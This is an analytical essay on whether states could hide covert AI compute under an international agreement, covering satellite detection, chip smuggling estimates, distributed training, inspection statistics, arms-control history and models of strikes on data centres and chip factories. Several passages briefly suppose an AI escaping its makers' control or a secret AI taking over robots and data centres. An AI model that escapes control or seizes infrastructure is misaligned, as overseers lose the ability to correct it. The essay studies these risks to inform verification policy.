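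The study follows a data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite picture taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Satellites are therefore good for checking claims about a known site, but they are much worse for finding an unknown one. A picture of the same land from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have been the start of many kinds of project. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even the largest data centres without knowing where to look.

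Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, launched in November 2025, tracks more than a dozen large sites from outside, using satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove, and work out how much power the site can use. For xAI's Colossus, this gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Colossus had 200,000 chips at 300 megawatts, so an analyst with only that range would have estimated between about 130,000 and 330,000 chips. The method is imprecise partly because pictures don't show how fast the fans are turning, and because some of Amazon's buildings have no clear signs of cooling.

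Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures reveal too little about the number and type of chips and the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that pictures cannot show the chips, but thinks they are good enough for rough estimates of capacity. Both could be right, since a rough estimate may be enough to choose which sites to inspect but not to tell whether a site has 50,000 chips too many.

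The American examples also rely on information that a secret Chinese project would not provide. In 2024 xAI received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its Memphis data center, and in April 2025 a commissioned flight photographed 35 there. Local people could complain because the permits were public and an aircraft could fly over the site. In China a foreign analyst would probably have neither permits nor aerial photographs and would have to rely more on satellites and spies.

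Satellites may get better at detecting the heat from data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which might show whether a building is in use. But factories are hot too, and software still can't reliably tell data centres from other industrial buildings. A state with better AI might be the first to automate the search, so a lead in models could help with enforcement. For now the Federation of American Scientists considers automated search mostly conceptual, partly because training such a system would take a great many labelled images.

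Informants can reveal projects that satellites miss. The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common reasons for doubting that companies could automate AI research in secret: a project is more likely to leak the more important it is and the more people know about it, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway, and a developer might need to serve many customers to train a powerful model, which would be hard to do secretly. A state can tell fewer people than a company could, and can punish leaks more severely. If research were automated, AI systems would do work that now takes hundreds of people, so there may be fewer potential informants as the projects become more dangerous.

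A large data centre is hard to hide if a state starts building it shortly before a deal. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to plan, build and bring into service. A big site that China began a year before a deal would probably still be under construction when inspectors arrived, and construction is when satellite images reveal the most. Smaller data centres can be harder to detect because they can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and may show none of the usual signs.

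### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes chip sales records a less reliable way to find hidden compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that six news outlets independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling. Together, the outlets' reports suggested that tens or hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024.

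Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's. It combines two separate estimates, one of the chips leaving legal supply chains and one of the chips on sale in China.

For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.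 If Megaspeed's missing chips did not go to China, the documented total would fall by about 40%.

Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations, then increases the result to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, which means three go undetected for every one detected, but it considers any rate from 10% to 80% plausible. Nobody has measured the true rate, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for other offences, including tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

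Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise them and some talk to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 dealers in 2024 and spoke to 25. To estimate smuggling from sales, Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by their likely sales, then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives about 700,000 chips.

The two estimates are close, and combining them as if their errors were independent gives a narrower interval than either has alone. The real uncertainty may be wider, because both depend heavily on press investigations and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk are also fairly close to Epoch AI's, but they provide less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its sales model from CNAS.

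Smuggled chips aren't necessarily available for a covert project. Many of the buyers in these reports are companies ordering a few hundred or a few thousand chips at a time, and they may be running them in ordinary data centres. To use those chips for a secret project, the Chinese government would have to find them and take them from their owners. But Epoch AI's methods are better suited to measuring commercial trade than a government's secret purchases. A government doesn't need to advertise, and it could also set aside domestically made chips, which never cross a border.

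Smuggling matters most to a state that wants to enforce limits through military action. Under an agreement, China would have some reason to find and declare smuggled chips. An attacker would have to find them without China's help, and destroying every data centre it had identified might leave much of the smuggled compute untouched.

### Plan A's estimate

Plan A's inspections and sales records would make hiding chips harder. Kokotajlo believes that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his 80,000 Hours interview.

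In a supplement on covert projects, his team estimates how much compute China could still hide. A reader quotes the figures under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research suggestions. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and did it competently, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time the deal began. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out the plan competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80% interval, so the team allows for a real chance that China could hide more. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 1.5% is slightly above this range, so it is a fairly pessimistic case.

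The median estimate of how much compute a state could hide is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance that someone discovers the project. At the average power consumption of AI chips in January 2026, that much compute would draw about a gigawatt, more than three times as much as Colossus. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but even half a gigawatt would be hard to hide in one place.

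Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips equals 3% of world compute at the end of 2025, more than double the top of Plan A's range. The two estimates are compatible, because many smuggled chips would be easy to find once inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. Their share is also shrinking. The scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by early 2029, of which 660,000 would be 0.33%. To keep a constant share hidden, a state would have to keep acquiring chips fast enough to match the growth in world compute, and each purchase would be another chance of detection.

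In the branch of the scenario where China runs a covert project, the project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the team's median estimate. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out that this project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. Without a deal, the leading companies would have got there in 2031, about a year after the deal takes effect, and the reader was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to do that one year's work.

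The team answered that compute is a key driver of progress. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development, so the covert project would have 200 times less compute than the rest of the world uses for that work. In its research suggestions, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion, its term for runaway automated AI research, six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

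The formula for the speedup after a collapse of Plan A, *s*^(log₁₀ *N*), also gives the slowdown from having *N* times less compute. The table uses it to calculate how many years covert projects of three sizes would need for work that would take one year with 100 million H100-equivalents. It includes results for Kokotajlo's lower figure of 3 for *s*.

| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Disadvantage | If *s* = 3 | If *s* = 6 | If *s* = 8 |
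|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the scenario) | 200 times | 13 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 1.5 million (median estimate) | 67 times | 7 years | 26 years | 44 years |
| 2.8 million (1.4% of the world total) | 36 times | 6 years | 16 years | 25 years |

Almost all of these times are long enough to give inspectors many chances to find the project. But they vary by a factor of about 20, and the table probably makes the covert project look too slow. It compares one project with all the AI research in the world, although the leading companies would not pool their chips. Against a single company with a fifth of that compute, the scenario's covert project would be at a 40-fold disadvantage and would need about 18 years when *s* is 6, which is closer to the scenario's figure of about 14 years. The rule also assumes that the covert project does all the work itself, when it could copy some of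 it.

It might even steal a finished model. The scenario assumes that the governments soon become confident they can prevent this, and the team says it is somewhat important to the plan that they eventually agree on this point. A thief would not have to train the model and would need compute mainly to run it. In that case a count of H100-equivalents could understate the danger, as it does with China's H20 chips.

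The team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still substantially uncertain about its numbers. Much of the uncertainty about *s* comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. The team thinks inspectors would very likely detect a project of the scenario's size, and it is more confident that better technology, such as reliable lie detectors, would rule out such a project by 2040. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world that had paused AI at the level of top human experts.

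### Better algorithms and a fixed stock of chips

The main objection to all these estimates is that they count chips, and the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI keeps falling. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, the scenario's 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do what would previously have taken five million, without the state hiding any more chips. After a hundredfold improvement, they could do the work of 50 million, which is half of what the world uses for AI research in early 2029 in the scenario.

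A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably publish an algorithm good enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on data centres will not help much after that. Another reader, commenting under the research suggestions, assumes that a human brain performs the equivalent of about a quadrillion operations per second. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million human-like minds. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write the software for such minds. Still, the comparison suggests that the median covert project might have enough hardware for superintelligence and lack only the right methods.

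Alexander accepts part of the argument, writing in Astral Codex Ten that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university has, agreements that don't depend on trust will become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He thinks governments could slow this down with modest measures but might need authoritarian ones to stop it, so he would rather finish making AI safe first.

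The team relies on Plan A's restrictions on new algorithms because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. The reader who raised the comparison with the brain asked what would prevent a covert project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The best available answer is that it would have few chips for experiments. Another participant in the discussion thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, either to discover the improvements or to benefit from them. If so, a small project would struggle to repeat it. The AI Futures Project would like to encourage methods that work only at large scale, since a covert project could read about them and still not be able to use them. This part of the defence depends on how software progress happens, which the organisation lists among the questions that need more research.

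Keeping research secret protects against terrorists and small countries much better than it protects the United States and China from each other. One participant points out that if the two governments supervised each other's laboratories and hid the results from everyone else, both would still learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. Either could then run it in secret on a modest number of chips.

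Hidden chips also wear out. One reader believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, a covert project that started with 500,000 would have about 160,000 after five years and 54,000 after ten. Algorithms would have to become about ten times as efficient over the decade to make up for the losses. If they became a hundred times as efficient, the surviving chips could do about ten times as much as the full stock could at the start. The project's capacity therefore depends on whether algorithms improve faster than chips fail, and on whether inspectors can prevent the state from obtaining replacements.

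The same hidden stock could matter more under a complete halt than under Plan A. One author imagines a covert project with 100,000 chips in 2040, ten years into a halt. The project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research, while everyone else has made no progress. A supporter of the halt replied that the world would have fewer robots and data centres for a secret AI to take over, and that other countries would probably notice if the AI started building its own.

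Being far ahead protects a state from a rival that wants to overtake it. It gives less protection against an AI that escapes its makers' control, because a covert project could build one without being ahead of anyone. That danger depends on whether the project has hidden enough chips to build such an AI, however many the leader has. The leading state's developers would probably be the first to find out how little compute a dangerous system takes. A lead of even a few months could give the state time to tighten inspections, provided it did not publish the method first.

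### Many small sites

A gigawatt of chips is hard to hide in one place, but split across 20 sites, it would be only 50 megawatts at each. That is at the bottom of the range the Federation of American Scientists studied, and smaller sites are even harder to recognise. Until recently, spreading chips out made them much less useful for training, because long-distance connections are slow.

Researchers have reduced this disadvantage. In DiLoCo, a method developed by Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of a model for a while before the sites combine their updates to the model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a newer version, Streaming DiLoCo, which reaches similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Clark points out that policies for controlling AI usually assume that powerful systems need a lot of compute in one place, and that distributed training weakens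 this assumption.

The evidence so far comes from fairly small models. DeepMind tested Streaming DiLoCo on models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The company Prime Intellect used an open version of the original method to train a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Clark. The largest models of early 2025 had hundreds of billions. These methods may work less well on larger models, and a project would also have to deal with sites that failed or fell behind. But with each improvement in these methods, Plan A would have to limit the data centres that serve customers to even slower connections.

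Automated AI research may be easier to disperse than a single training run. Thousands of AI systems could do research in different buildings and share their results in short messages, as human researchers do, and many of their experiments would be small. Training a large new model would still require putting many chips in one place or using a distributed training method like DiLoCo.

Dispersal has a drawback for the state, because every additional site needs people, electricity and deliveries. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding any one site in a given year, and the chances were independent, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20. Finding one site might be enough to prove that the state had broken an agreement. It would be much less useful to an attacker, who would have found a twentieth of the chips and would have to look for the rest after the state knew that someone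 was searching.

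## Why proving that no secret project exists is harder than hiding one

Inspectors could prove that a state had broken an AI agreement by finding one hidden data centre, but searching a thousand empty buildings would not prove that it had complied, because the chips might be somewhere else. Even an honest government would struggle to prove its compliance, because it can only show inspectors more empty buildings.

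In April 1993, about a week after South Africa revealed that it had once built nuclear weapons, senior African officials met in Harare and discussed whether to believe that the weapons were gone. PPNN's *Africa and Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1993), the report of the meeting, found South Africa's account believable but said it would be inherently difficult to convince other states of a negative. South Africa eventually convinced them. Iraq had also given up its weapons but could not convince the United States, which invaded in 2003.

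### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a covert AI project. If the project exists, the government's inspectors and spies have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. If it doesn't exist, they still have a 5% chance of raising one, perhaps because they mistake a factory for a data centre. In 1,000 such cases, they would detect 80 of the 100 real projects and miss 20. They would also raise 45 false alarms in the 900 cases with no project.

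If the inspectors raise no alarm, the chance that a project exists falls to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%. If they raise an alarm, the chance rises to 80 in 125, or 64%, so more than a third of alarms would be false. The table shows the results for other starting levels of suspicion, with equally accurate inspectors.

| Chance of a project before the search | After no alarm | After an alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
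|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.3% | 87% | 13% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% | 36% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 46% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 86% |

A successful agreement would make a larger share of alarms false. If it deterred nearly everyone from cheating, the chance of a secret project before any alarm might be 1%, and about six out of seven alarms would be false.

This matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to strike. Suppose a strike would end a real project and would do the attacker the same harm, including from any retaliation, whether or not the project existed. The strike would be worthwhile only if the harm from a real project exceeded the harm from the strike divided by the probability that the project was real. The project would have to be about 1.6 times as harmful as the strike if that probability were 64%, and about seven times as harmful if it were 14%, which is demanding if the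 strike might lead to nuclear war.

The government could wait for a second check. If that check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, a second alarm would raise the probability that a secret project exists from 64% to 97%, and a clean result would lower it to 27%. Waiting makes sense if the project is years from completion, but much less if automated AI research might complete it in months. The government could also require stronger evidence before counting a result as an alarm. If that reduced false alarms from 5% to 1% but reduced detection from 80% to 60%, an alarm would be right 87% of the time, but the inspectors would miss twice as many real projects.

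Another clean search should reassure the government only if it could catch what earlier searches missed. If so, a 10% chance that a secret project exists would fall to about 0.5% after two clean searches and 0.1% after three. But if the rival had put its chips in a kind of building that inspectors never examine, ten searches would miss them just as one would. An honest state that underwent ten searches would also have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

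### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why even an honest state often refuses to give inspectors unrestricted access. Inspectors who can tell whether a base contains banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it had learned. If any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, no deal is possible, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race.

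Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count battleships without anyone's permission. Checking air and land forces would have required inspections, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain opposed these inspections because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. Its ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to help defend the French.

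The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 avoided the problem through narrower inspections. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, but then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons factories. It later proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

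An AI agreement would need similar compromises. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Plan A deliberately accepts some of this danger so that each side can destroy the other's new compute. But governments would probably not accept it for data centres that process intelligence or plan military operations, where a state might hide a covert project. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left a similar gap. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

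Devices that reveal only one fact might help, as the sensor did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that would report how much power chips used and how much data they exchanged, but nothing about the computation itself. Expert opinion on more ambitious checks built into the chips ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

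False alarms add to the difficulty. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state that keeps the rules may be punished anyway and so has less reason to keep them.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a nuclear weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, calls this one of the most intrusive inspection regimes ever forced on a defeated state.

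That summer Iraq secretly destroyed its remaining banned weapons, but it kept lying, and inspectors did not uncover its biological weapons programme until 1995. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes Iraq as trapped by then, because both admitting more about its past weapons and continuing to deny them made other countries unlikely to lift their sanctions. A Belfer Center seminar summary, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but his officials still acted as if they had something to hide.

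Saddam had reason to keep inspectors out even though he had no weapons to hide. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and according to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The most contentious sites were his palaces and the offices of the security service that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. Senior American officials took his refusals to allow access as evidence of weapons.

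UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. Hans Blix, who led them, reported in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that they had conducted more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. He said they had found no banned chemical or biological weapons except a few empty chemical munitions. But an Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the agent existed, and said it was Iraq's job to prove that it did not.

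Iraq could not easily prove that it had destroyed its weapons. It suggested measuring what its staff had poured into the ground more than a decade earlier, but Blix's experts doubted this would work. It also listed 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. The inspectors had time to interview only a handful of them before withdrawing on 18 March, the day before the war began. In June, Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) reported no evidence that the programmes had continued or resumed, but the list of missing items was as long as when the inspections started.

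American analysts had a reason to discount the empty searches. According to TIME's summary of the CIA's later explanation, Saddam had lied about his weapons before, so the agency believed he was still lying. If an analyst is 90% sure that a country has weapons, and thinks inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding them, a clean inspection should lower the analyst's estimate only to 88%. If the analyst instead expects an 80% chance of detection, the estimate should drop to 64% after one clean inspection and 7% after three. Clean inspections are therefore weaker evidence of innocence when a country is known for hiding weapons well.

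Political scientists disagree about whether better inspections could have prevented the Iraq War. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped pursuing weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that continuous access to every possible site would have been enough, and that American-led investigators had something close to it after the invasion. But the United States, though overwhelmingly stronger than Iraq, got a convincing answer only after it had overthrown the government and occupied the country. It could not do that to China, so military superiority short of dominance may do little to help prove that a rival has no secret project.

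The investigators also found that Saddam had planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Even perfect proof in 2002 that the programmes had stopped would have applied only to that year, so inspectors would have had to stay to make sure he did not restart them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and appeared to develop medicines and vaccines.

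Western governments got a warning in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The cause remained in dispute until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when researchers visited the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked directly downwind of the laboratory.

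In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that seemed suited to making weapons, but their hosts insisted that the research was defensive. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Finding suspicious equipment may not prove a violation if the equipment has a legitimate use. A large hall of undeclared AI chips would be hard to explain innocently. A declared data centre doing forbidden research would be more like Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme run under civilian cover, because the same chips could be serving customers.

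Biopreparat also weakens the hope that an insider will always reveal a secret project, because it hid its main purpose from Western governments for about 15 years despite its huge staff. But it faced no regular inspections, so it is weak evidence of how well a state could hide a project under an agreement that required them. Biological weapons are also easier to hide than large-scale AI, because a laboratory can grow a new stock from a small sample and needs far less than a gigawatt of electricity.

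### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them in secret. In September 1991 it signed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declared its enriched uranium. The agreement did not require South Africa to mention the weapons, and the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the declaration left them out.

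A year later, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that the list of facilities or the uranium inventory was incomplete. The agency's team had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a metal building that the South Africans described as an air force store and workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a weapon there, but it had dug two shafts for that purpose in the 1970s. The agency learned of this after President de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. Some outsiders had already guessed that the programme had existed, because the declared stock of highly enriched uranium was so large.

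After the disclosure, inspectors concentrated on the uranium. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they examined many thousands of operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the production plant could have made, and found the declared amount consistent with that estimate. They also traced the uranium that had gone into the weapons back to civilian stores. South Africa could therefore account for the material that any bomb would need, instead of having to prove directly that no bomb existed anywhere. As PPNN put it in the Harare report, no quantity of blueprints or other components would let South Africa make a weapon without that material.

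South Africa's accounting was incomplete. The country had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium its weapons programme used, because it considered them ordinary metals, and it had destroyed many of the documents about the weapons. But the plant had kept production records going back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required only five years' worth. Iraq had much less evidence to offer. In February 2003, Blix met a South African delegation that had come to Baghdad to explain how its country had won the world's confidence, but by then Iraq could not recover the evidence it had destroyed in 1991.

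South Africa also gave up less by being open than Saddam would have. According to Kelley, the agency agreed in advance to two limits. Inspectors could not ask which foreign suppliers had helped the programme, because the suppliers might be prosecuted for breaking sanctions, and they could not examine the weapons' delivery systems, because this might reveal South Africa's conventional military strength. In Kelley's view, neither limit hindered the inspection. Kelley was the only weapons engineer on the agency's staff, and investigating the weapons themselves took about 30 days of fieldwork.

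The extent of the dismantling was clear within six months. But it took until 2010, after South Africa had accepted broader inspections, for the agency to formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. A government deciding whether to trust an AI agreement probably could not wait 17 years for such a conclusion.

South Africa's case is good evidence that a state can prove it has disarmed if it wants outsiders to believe it and has kept its records. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors can expose a state that wants to deceive them, because South Africa revealed the programme itself. China and the United States would probably fall between South Africa and Iraq. Each might want the other to believe it, but each would have far more military secrets to protect than South Africa did.

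### Excluding only the projects that matter

Inspectors only have to rule out a project large enough to be dangerous, not every hidden chip. The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations but accepted this because small ones would not change the balance of power. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring never has to be perfect, because the inspected state is better off with the deal than without it and so has something to lose if it is caught.

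Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, their condition for deterring a cheat is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it in that period if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat can lose, *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented values, that *S* is 10, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If the project has a 1% chance of success each year, cheating is not worthwhile even without monitoring. At 5%, inspectors need a 37% chance of catching it each year to deter cheating, and at 10% they need 89%. A small project that would take decades therefore needs little monitoring, while one that could use automated research to succeed quickly might need more than any inspectors could provide.

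Inspectors could check for hidden AI chips much as the IAEA checked for hidden uranium in South Africa, by comparing a factory's records with its capacity. They could then trace where the chips went. Inspectors could also count chips individually, whereas the IAEA had to allow for uranium that stuck to pipes or that the plant had measured badly. But the count would have to be very accurate. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, an error of 0.25% could conceal the 500,000 in Plan A's covert project. Counting chips also wouldn't show whether a state had kept a copy of a model it had promised to delete.

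Other kinds of evidence could cover some of these gaps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including customs records, financial monitoring and interviews with developers. An alarm from customs records would be a useful check on one from a satellite, because the two would usually be wrong for different reasons.

Whistleblowers could reveal what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme that gives 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties to people who report securities fraud. In 2018 three people who had exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A government could stop its researchers from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Such interviews worked poorly in Iraq, where several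 witnesses refused to speak unless an official was present or they could record the conversation. Automated research could make whistleblowing rarer still. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a developer can monitor everything its AI workers do and erase their memories, and that outsiders might dismiss a human whistleblower's warning as hype.

Repeated checks help most against slow projects. If inspectors had an independent 20% chance of finding a covert project each year, they would have an 89% chance of finding a ten-year project before it finished. If better algorithms shortened the project to two years, the inspectors' chance would fall to 36%.

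## How long an attack on AI infrastructure would delay a rival

A state that found its rival's AI project might still be unable to stop it. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a July 2026 strike model, suggests that even a large attack on data centres and chip factories would delay a determined rival by only about one to five years. In every scenario where the attack came in the last year before the rival reached superintelligence, the delay was three years or less.

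### How the strike model works

The model's target is the amount of "effective compute" a country needs to train either an AI that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence. Effective compute treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new method halves the operations needed to train a given AI, each chip provides twice as much effective compute. The delay is how much later the country reaches the target if its AI infrastructure is attacked than if it is not.

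The model relies on Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, for the growth of the world's compute. Dean expected the total to grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. His forecast has been close so far. He expected 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were running.

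The delay also depends on how compute translates into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews earlier models of this relationship, which divide AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. These models use the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers to calculate how fast algorithms improve. An attack on chips would therefore also slow the development of algorithms that need fewer chips.

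The American share of compute, and its distribution among sites, come from Epoch AI's data. In the model, China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, which falls to 9% by the time of the attack because the United States partly cuts off legal imports, smuggling and rented chips. The 14% comes from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world total. ChinaTalk got nearly the same figure by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5%, but it counts only the chips they own, while ChinaTalk also counts those they rent.

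ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers rent about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, more than a third of their total. Destroying 90% of the chips inside China would therefore remove only about 58% of the compute they can use. The United States could try to cut off the rented compute by regulating cloud companies, which would be much less dangerous than bombing data centres in Malaysia.

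### Attacks on data centres alone

The model's minimal attacks hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. A few dozen data centres could hold most of a country's compute, so an attacker might destroy 50% to 90% of it by hitting only those sites. In the model, the defender reached superintelligence only slightly later even after losing 90% of its compute.

The main reason is that most of the compute the defender will eventually use has not been built yet. The table shows how quickly a country would recover if it lost 90% of its compute but kept installing new chips as planned. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute tripled in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that growth will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

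| Yearly growth in compute | Time to regain the pre-attack level | Share of planned compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 70% | 90% |
| 2.25 times | 9.5 months | 60% | 82% |
| 1.25 times | 2.9 years | 28% | 42% |

The model's result therefore depends heavily on fast growth. An attack in the early 2030s could do lasting damage if growth had slowed by then, as Europe 2031 forecasts, and the rival had not already reached superintelligence.

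The defender would also need data centres for its new chips. Large ones take 18 to 30 months to build, so chips that arrived in the first year after an attack would mostly go to sites already under construction. If the attacker destroyed those sites too, the defender could be left with chips it could not run. It might put them in existing commercial buildings, but the recovery would probably still take longer than the table shows.

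### Attacks on chip production

Attacks on chip production gave a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Destroying the world's few frontier chip factories and packaging plants would probably cut production of new compute by more than 90% for years, even if their suppliers survived. An attacker could achieve much of this by hitting only TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, and SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer.

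These attacks have to come early because they cannot affect chips that are already installed. Suppose a rival will reach superintelligence when the world has the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean forecast for the end of 2027. About 82% of that compute did not exist yet at the end of 2025, and the share still to be built would fall to 60% by the end of 2026 and about 20% by the end of September 2027. A government would therefore have to attack when it had the least evidence that the rival's project was dangerous.

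CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast companies can add AI compute and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, which supports the assumption that lost factories would be slow to replace. But a partial attack might achieve much less. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. If TSMC lost half of those lines, it could still make the planned number of AI chips by making fewer chips for phones and computers. Packaging, which connects a chip to its memory, has less slack because AI chips already use most of the capacity for advanced packaging.

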